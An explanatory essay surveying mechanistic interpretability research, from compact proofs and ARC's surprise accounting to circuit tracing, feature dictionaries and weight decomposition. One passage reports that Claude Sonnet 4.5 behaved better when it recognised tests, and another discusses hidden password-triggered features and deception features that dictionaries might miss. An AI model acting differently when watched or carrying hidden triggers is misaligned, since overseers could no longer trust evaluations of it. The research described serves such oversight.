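Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity. If researchers succeed, they should be able to prove what the network does without running every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs right.

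The networks have one layer, which uses attention to combine information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers receive much more attention and that the network then copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

That is just enough to handle the hardest inputs. For (62, 62, 63, 62), if each 62 has a weight of 1, the 63 has a weight of 3.4. The 63 then gets 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the other 47%. If the network copies both numbers equally strongly, it outputs 63. With a multiplier below 3, the three 62s would together get more attention than the 63, and the network would output 62.

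Each proof consists of a calculation on one network's weights and a general argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, and three of them illustrate the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
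|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This always gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input (50, 7, 20, 10), the proof keeps 50 as the largest number and 10 in the last position, where the network gives its answer. It checks simpler inputs that use only one of the other two numbers, such as (50, 7, 7, 10) and (50, 20, 20, 10). If the network is right about all of these, it must also be right about (50, 7, 20, 10), because the effect of 7 and 20 together lies between the effects of either alone.

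The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The number of cases scales with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power, which gives the proof its name. The proof also calculates the contribution of each part of the network once and reuses it. Together, these two steps make it about four million times shorter than a brute-force proof.

The shorter proof loses some accuracy because it relies on worst-case assumptions. If the network fails on one of the simpler inputs, the proof can't count the inputs that depend on that input as correct, even if the network gets them right.

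A sub-cubic proof avoids listing even the combinations of three numbers. The attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about what the network copies from them. This lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

Knowing which quantities hardly vary also makes worst-case bounds less pessimistic. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Let f be −10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and let g be 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2. The sum is always 0. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, which is too low because the two minima use different values of y. If the researchers know that g hardly depends on z, the proof can add g's average over z for each y to f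 before minimising, which gives the correct answer, 0. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the free quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. The count is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the sub-cubic one. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer quantities unexplained. Among proofs that used the same simplification of the attention weights, the guarantee was usually better when the simplification fitted the network more closely.

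### Errors without a pattern

Structureless error, as Gross and colleagues call it, prevents a short proof from also giving a tight guarantee. A description such as "larger numbers get more attention" leaves out small effects in the weights. If these effects have no known pattern, a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way.

Suppose a simplification leaves out 1,000 effects that each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their directions are independent and random, the total error will typically be about 0.3. If they all point the same way, it will be 10. A proof that can't rule out the case where they all align has to allow for an error about 30 times the typical one.

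Something similar happened with the attention weights, which the network calculates by multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). A simple approximation to the final product had a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up.

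The researchers knew how these networks find the largest number, and their description was right about nearly every input. But to prove that, they also had to account for everything the description left out, and they couldn't find a much shorter way to check the copying step. Their networks had only one layer and no blocks of ordinary units such as ReLUs, so proofs for larger networks could be much harder.

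The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches AI safety and helped fund the project, responded by no longer requiring proof. In its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC proposed assuming that unexplained effects are unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. Mathematicians reason this way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nobody has proved it. Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, applied the idea to the network that finds the largest of several numbers. According to ARC, his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proven bound, such an estimate can be too high if the assumption is wrong.

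### How surprising is the result now?

ARC needed a way to judge explanations that aren't proofs, and proposed surprise accounting. Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and three heads in a row carry three. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that could easily have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation is whatever remains unlikely after someone accepts the explanation. These two correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

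ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs can be set in 256 ways. With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss and carries one bit of surprise, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" for three of the four combinations it can receive. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. The 256 results now take 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106, bits, so the total falls to about 107 bits.

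The two halves of the circuit feeding the final OR gate are exact opposites. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. One half is therefore true whenever the other is false, so the OR gate always outputs "true". Checking the pattern takes 15 bits for the NOT gates and seven for the AND and OR gates, and the final gate takes one more. No uncertainty about the output remains, so the total is 23 bits.

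The totals depend on what someone thinks the circuit could have been. The OR gate takes one bit to specify only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. For a trained network, it is less obvious which alternatives to count.

A lookup table can also pass this test. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, ARC regards the table as good enough. This fits the result that most functions have no description much shorter than their table.

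### Estimating accuracy without sampling

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained neural networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. ARC offers the networks as test cases for attempts to understand a neural network completely.

For ARC, an explanation of such a network is a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the network's structure without assuming that it will behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a system whose average output is 0 according to a rough analysis, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A statistician would estimate an average of about 1. If the system has 20 input bits, a mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the tests change the estimate only for the inputs tested. The estimate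 can rise to 1 only if someone finds a reason in the system's structure for the other outputs to be 1 too.

A mechanistic estimate can still involve checking many cases. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs. Someone might analyze the circuit and find that only the first ten bits affect the output. They could then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and find that 49% of them give 1, with no further reason why. This explanation combines a fact about the whole circuit, which reduces 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to 1,024 cases, with a check of every case.

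ARC judges these estimates by two standards. The easier one is whether an estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The harder one uses surprise accounting, under which ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection needed to produce the network in training. For instance, choosing one network out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits.

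### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail receives two numbers and has to give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. It has two ReLU units, reads the numbers one after the other, and is wrong on about one input in 13,000.

Let x be the first number and y the second. ARC begins by rescaling the units in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. Multiplying out the weights then shows what the two units, u and v, contain after the network has read both numbers:

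- if x is positive, u = ReLU(y − ax) and v = ReLU(cx − y);
- if x is negative, u = ReLU(y − bx) and v = ReLU(dx − y).

The weights a and d are at most 1, while b and c are at least 1. The network answers "first" if pu is larger than qv and "second" if it is smaller, where p and q are positive numbers that also come from the weights. The plane of all possible pairs (x, y) divides into six regions:

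| x | y | Units that are on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above cx | u | "first", always right |
| positive | between ax and cx | both | right unless x and y are almost equal |
| positive | below ax | v | "second", always right |
| negative | above dx | u | "first", always right |
| negative | between bx and dx | both | right unless x and y are almost equal |
| negative | below bx | v | "second", always right |

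For example, when x is positive and y is greater than cx, y is larger than x because c is at least 1. Only u is active, so the network outputs "first", which is correct. The other three regions with one active unit work the same way.

In the regions where both units are on, the units compete. For positive x, the network answers "first" when

(p + q)y > (pa + qc)x.

The network would be right every time if p + q and pa + qc were equal, because the condition would then be y > x. In the trained network, these two sums agree to within about one part in 2,048, and so do the corresponding numbers for negative x. The network therefore makes mistakes only when x and y differ by less than about 0.05%.

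The error rate can be calculated with simple geometry. ARC draws x and y from bell curves centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The mistakes lie in two thin wedges along the line y = x, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together they cover 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it this well, while the calculation takes a few operations.

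ARC's surprise account for this explanation is as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1;
- 4 bits for comparing the effects of x and y in the four regions where one unit is on;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, though the formulas above suggest that the four comparisons already follow from the sizes of a, b, c and d, in which case 36 would be fairer. ARC thinks that training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection, and is "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding. The analysis also shows that setting a, b, c and d all to 1 gives a better network, which never makes a mistake in exact arithmetic.

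This is a complete explanation made of local ones. Each of the six regions has its own formula, x and y determine which formula applies, and together the regions cover every pair of numbers. It also shows which inputs the network gets wrong. But ARC found it mainly by checking each region in turn, and wouldn't accept this method for a much deeper network, where the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth and a list of them could contain far more information than the weights.

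### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has 32 parameters. It takes three numbers and correctly identifies the position of the second largest 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to replace several similar calculations with one, because they considered checking every region too crude even at this size. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC says it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

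ARC still doesn't understand a network with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort. The network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

Five of its units have jobs that people can describe. Suppose the network has read 3, 9, 8 and 5 so far. To a good approximation, the five units contain:

- unit 2: the largest number before the latest one, which is 9;
- unit 4: how much the latest number raised the maximum, which is 0;
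- unit 7: the maximum minus the latest number, which is 9 − 5 = 4;
- unit 6: the same calculation without the 8, which is also 4;
- unit 1: the same calculation without the 9, which is 8 − 5 = 3.

ARC built a network by hand to find the second largest of ten numbers. It calculates the maximum with each number left out in turn. In an example where each result is the maximum minus 5, leaving out the 8 keeps the result at 4, but leaving out the 9 lowers it to 3. The 9 must therefore be the largest number, and the second largest is 3 + 5 = 8. The hand-built network is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16.

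ARC hasn't been able to explain the accuracy of the whole network from these five units. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, which makes them harder to study separately. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built version. Its descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units. As with the proofs about the largest of four numbers, an explanation needs to account for what the approximations leave out, even when much of the algorithm is known.

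Readers have tried to get further in the comments on ARC's post, though their reports are informal, unfinished and apparently unreviewed. One commenter found that the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, but only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The commenter hadn't yet studied ten of the other units and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

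Another commenter, Keane, replaced all but the two largest numbers in each input with zeros, and the network then got every answer right. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Disabling almost any unit badly damaged the network's accuracy, so few units seemed redundant.

Keane also described how the network's internal state encodes the position of the second-largest number. Someone then asked for a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy based on that description. Such an estimate would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

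Keane replied that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large number arrives. If the pattern is known, the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation, with a different calculation for each of the 90 combinations of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. This is again a set of local explanations with a selection rule, and the set is small enough to be manageable. But the selection rule requires knowing where the two largest numbers are, which is nearly the answer the network is supposed to find. The stable patterns also seem to describe the simplified inputs best, while the mistakes that still need explaining occur on the full inputs. Keane wasn't sure that the reply met the request.

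### Success on networks that have learned nothing

ARC has since done better with much larger networks, but only untrained ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, without running it.

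On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases, it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. It could sometimes estimate the probability of events too rare to show up in a sample of practical size.

The method works because random weights have no structure, so it is safe to assume that most effects are unrelated. Training creates structure, and a method for trained networks would need a way to choose which of the many possible patterns to track. An ARC researcher writes in a later overview of ARC's research that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

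### What a correct average leaves out

The proofs and the mechanistic estimates both concern average accuracy. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the average is over all 16,777,216 inputs, weighted equally. For the AlgZoo networks described here, it is over numbers drawn from bell curves. A proof or estimate can be correct about the average without explaining how the network behaves on particular inputs.

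A typical network of the first kind is 99.92% accurate, so it gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. A proof that the network is right at least 95.3% of the time doesn't explain what it outputs for those inputs. A proof of 100% accuracy would close this gap, because the task specifies the correct answer to every input.

The same is true of the network with 432 parameters. If someone deduced from its weights that it is right exactly 95.3% of the time, ARC would call that a major breakthrough, provided the method also worked as well as sampling on similar networks. But the figure alone wouldn't identify the 4.7% of inputs that the network gets wrong. ARC's general conjecture about matching sampling requires the same explanation to help answer many different questions about a network, but the answers only have to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions.

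For the network with ten parameters, ARC has explained both the error rate across inputs and the answers to individual inputs. It calculated the error rate from formulas that give the network's answer to every pair of numbers.

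## How much of a large language model do present explanations cover?

In ARC's ten-parameter network, a short formula describes what each unit does. A single unit in a language model may respond to several unrelated things and so have no single function to describe.

A common explanation for this is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units. For example, two units can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120° apart. If only one concept is present at a time, it can be identified from the two units together, but the first unit alone can't distinguish the second concept from the third because its value is −0.5 for both.

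Researchers call these patterns features. They are inside the network, unlike the input features on a loan application. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on. Given a layer's activity x, it chooses strengths h₁, h₂ and so on, none of them negative, and rebuilds the activity as x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …. Training typically minimises

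‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person or another language model then labels each feature from the texts on which it is most active. A larger λ usually makes the features easier to label but the copy less accurate.

### A graph for one prompt

A dictionary describes the activity in a layer but not how the network produced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary units called MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the network's state at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The Anthropic researchers trained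 transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

They then explain the model's output on one prompt as follows:

1. Swap the MLPs for the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model".
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the replacement's attention at the values recorded there.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's, add the difference back as an error term. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
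4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The arrow from one feature to another shows the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them.
5. Delete the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, then group similar features by hand.
6. Suppress a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

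Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, the simplest kind of which is a tangent. Like a tangent, the replacement is built to match exactly at one input, and it has no stated range of inputs over which it is valid.

One of their graphs explains how Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features combine the last digits, 6 and 9, into "ends in 5", while others estimate the sum as roughly 92. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model output 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it output 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2 and the same pattern would give 92.

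### How much the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

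The error terms make the outputs match the model's, but nobody can interpret them, and no arrows in the graph lead into them. In one sample graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. Deleting minor nodes with the default settings leaves a graph with about a tenth as many nodes that accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

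The Anthropic team estimates that its graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it has tried. That is a judgement about prompts the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of all inputs. Even the successful graphs are incomplete, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as showing a model's steps "(partially)".

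Many failures involve attention, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this word came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention selected it. Presumably, attention selected it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits the step that picks out 1945.

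The researchers also couldn't trace what made Haiku refuse a malware request with scrambled letters and capitals, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. They suggest that the transcoder does badly here because the prompt is unlike typical text.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

Part of the weight between two features depends on the attention pattern in a particular prompt, and the rest is the same for all prompts. This fixed part, V, measures how well the patterns that feature s adds to the network's state match the pattern that feature t responds to. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use these fixed weights to describe how the replacement model works in general.

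The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share the same space, so nearly every pair has some connection, and many strong connections are between features that are never active together on ordinary text. The researchers filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where aₛ and aₜ are the features' activities and E is an average over a sample of text. The adjusted weights are easier to interpret, but they no longer describe every input. If an unusual prompt activated two features that are never active together in the sample, the connection between them would matter, yet its adjusted weight is zero.

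The filter also removes some connections that matter on ordinary text. If feature s always prevents feature t from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the effect. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress those features. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing why the features for declining were inactive.

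The approach worked best on addition. Only 10,000 prompts add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could record each feature's activity on all of them. Most connections then made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for "ends in 5". The researchers also used the full record to correct earlier mistakes. From sample texts alone, they had thought a "6 + 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5.

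They can also prove that the model needs such intermediate features. A feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one must also pass the threshold, even though neither sum is 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers.

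Outside arithmetic, explanations of different prompts may have no features in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. Twelve correct graphs would therefore not reveal one general rule for when the model writes "during". The researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, but manual grouping makes it hard to test whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

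### Could someone check every feature?

A proposal known as enumerative safety would use a complete dictionary of a model's features to make a claim about all inputs. Someone would check every feature to confirm that none represents anything dangerous, such as a plan to deceive the user. If the dictionary were complete and contained no dangerous features, no prompt could activate one.

Explaining a model through its features is attractive because a list of features is far shorter than a list of inputs. At one minute each, checking 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. A large team or an automated labeller could do that. By comparison, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are just ten tokens long.

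However, current dictionaries are incomplete. A dictionary learns features that help reconstruct its training texts, so it is likely to miss features that never appear in them. A model with a hidden response to a secret password could have such a feature. The reconstruction errors might also contain dangerous features, even if the average error is low.

There is also no single correct dictionary. Suppose one dictionary represents a concept with a single pattern at strength 1, while another contains two copies of the pattern, each at strength 0.5. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, and both incur the same penalty, λ. In practice, the two copies might be active in different contexts and receive different labels. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which specialised features leave holes in general ones. For example, a feature might respond to American cities except New York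 and Los Angeles. A general feature for deception might have similar holes, or might be missing because the dictionary had split it into many narrow features with harmless labels.

The most basic objection is that features may not account for everything a network does. The "strong" feature hypothesis is that they do, so that understanding the features would mean understanding the whole computation. Dennett described a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early because of how its rules work together, although nothing in the program represents that aim. Likewise, a language model might deceive people through a combination of features that each look harmless. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a harmful combination could involve more than two features. Checking each feature individually would therefore not be enough without an account of how they interact,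 and researchers have so far been unable to derive one from the fixed weights for most of the model.

### The ambitious and the pragmatic programmes

These difficulties have divided researchers over whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now works on specific safety problems and measures success on tasks with a clear result. It wrote that "grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach" and that dictionaries have a significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away".

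The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy but couldn't tell what a lower error meant for understanding the model. It also predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but this was mostly false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

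Its main example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, while knowing very little about the rest of the model.

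*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the original goal "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao argues that methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning, especially on future systems that differ from current ones. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions about a program are wrong.

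Gao thinks progress towards this goal is measurable. One test replaces a feature's real activity with the activity its written description predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. He concedes that the strongest tests researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero" for every existing method, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as a reason to work towards harder tests. AlgZoo provides small networks that researchers can try to understand fully.

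He also points to simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team does this by training new models with few connections. Gao also acknowledges that randomly chosen parts of these models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

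The two sides are closer than their names suggest. The DeepMind team writes that it "can't rule out" success for more ambitious goals, and Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible". DeepMind's Neel Nanda seems more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda warned that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead". The two sides still disagree mostly about how to judge research. The DeepMind team wants ambitious work to show results on practical tasks too. One reader of the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries.

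A reader of Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change the answer. The reader thinks this is impossible because AI systems inherit so much detail from the world. If the reader is right, being certain of even one local explanation may require knowledge of the whole model.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, responds to the related worry that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity, because networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Determinism does help, since researchers can repeat any run exactly and record every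 value. But nobody designs a network's weights, and biologists make progress without predicting what an organism will do in every possible situation.

### Taking the weights apart

Another reader, a mathematician, asked Gao whether explanations of many small sets of data might cover all the relevant data without adding up to an explanation of the whole. A method published in April 2026 tries to prevent this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a model's weights instead of its activity. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

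W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece measures how strongly the layer's input points in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. An explanation of one output is then a short list of pieces that are enough to produce it.

Such lists could be perfect and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and his co-authors imagine inventing a separate piece for each text in the training data, designed to give the right output for that text alone. Each output would then have a one-piece explanation, but together the pieces would be "a giant lookup table". To rule this out, they require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is wholly or partly switched off.

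This requirement is what allows explanations to be joined. Suppose the pieces in S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. A model containing both sets should still give about the right output on each input:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

The invented pieces fail because the one made for x₂ would interfere with the output on x₁. If the condition held throughout, researchers could start by explaining the model's behaviour on single inputs, combine those explanations to cover behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the whole model.

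Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They divided all 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs into pieces, but not the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

They measured performance by the model's average loss on validation text, where lower is better. They also report how far through its training the original model had been when it had the same loss:

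| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The range in the last row depends on how strictly the researchers define "needed". The percentages look alarming partly because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. At a loss of 3.02, the typical probability given to the correct next token is about 27% lower than in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite for comparison an earlier experiment in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training. They warn that the two models may not be comparable.

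The researchers also tested the worst case by searching for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. Removing some pieces that the method had marked as unneeded could therefore change the output drastically, so the condition for joining explanations doesn't hold in general.

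Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this resistance to damage is necessary. Requiring the output to survive every possible removal might rule out good short explanations, because a search over removals can exploit many tiny, patternless effects in parts of the model that are barely active. Gross and his co-authors had a similar problem when they had to assume that small errors in their networks all pointed the same way. The suggested compromise is to require only that the output survive the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about.

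Dividing the weights into pieces is also only a first step towards explaining them. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the pieces work together in two case studies, on closing brackets and on choosing between words such as "his" and "her". They call their explanations incomplete because they haven't worked out how the pieces interact inside the model's non-linear units.

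## When is a computational system completely understood?

Anyone who calls an explanation incomplete, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, needs some idea of what a complete one would include. Philosophers have several such ideas, which are easier to compare using a small chess program with public code, because nothing about it is hidden.

Suppose the program chooses its moves like this:

1. It lists every legal move and every legal reply to each.
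2. After each reply, it adds up the values of its own remaining pieces and subtracts the opponent's. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.
3. It scores each move by the worst total that any reply could leave. A move that leaves no legal reply scores 1,000 if it is checkmate and 0 if it is stalemate.
4. It plays the move with the highest score. If several tie, it plays the first in alphabetical order.

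The input is the position on the chessboard and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, but the code would fit on a few pages.

Chess players name each square by its column, from a to h, and its row, from 1 to 8. As White, the program always begins by moving the pawn on a2 to a3. None of its 20 legal first moves lets Black capture anything, so all score 0, and "a2a3" comes first in alphabetical order. Suppose Black then moves a pawn from e7 to e5, which opens a diagonal from Black's bishop to the pawn on a3. The program moves that pawn again, to a4.

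A human player would have left the pawn on a3. Three white pieces protect it, so Black would be giving up a bishop for a pawn by capturing it. But the program stops counting after Black's reply, before White can take the bishop. Only the move to a4 scores 0. After each of the other 18 legal moves, Black can capture a pawn, so those moves all score −1.

### Everything there is to tell

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an "ideal explanatory text" containing the whole story of why something happened. For a caused event, the text would trace every causal chain leading to it, describe the mechanisms and derive all the laws involved, at every level of analysis. For the move to a4, it would include the totals for all 570 positions the program examined, the electric currents in the chip, and the programmer's reasons for stopping the count after one reply.

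Nobody could write this text down. Railton points out that it would be infinite if time had no beginning or could be divided without end. He thinks the real aim of science is to be able, in principle, to produce any part of the text. Scientists divide this work. For example, a chemist can ignore how a substance came to be where it is on the earth's surface because a geologist studies that. If people couldn't fill in some part of the text even in principle, they don't completely understand the event.

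On this view, everyday explanations are reports about the text. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it would help a person answer questions about the text correctly. "The bishop could take the pawn" conveys a small but central part of the text. Railton admits that "the text has more than a hundred words" is also slightly explanatory by this measure, but he puts it at the bottom of the scale.

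The ideal text requires more than a complete record of what a system did. Railton discusses a gas whose molecules obey deterministic laws. Its full history would trace every collision, but a reader could miss that almost any other starting arrangement would have led to the same temperature and pressure. He counts this insensitivity as a feature of the process that a good explanation brings out. Similarly, the 570 totals don't show that the pieces protecting the pawn made no difference. To see that, someone has to consider positions without those pieces.

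Räz objects that nobody could grasp a very long history, and the same objection applies to this text. Erasmus and colleagues hold the opposite view, based on an "indefeasibility thesis" that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. In the oldest of the four models of explanation they consider, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. If we replace one of the laws with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it, the deduction still works. They make similar arguments for explanations that cite statistics, causes or mechanisms.

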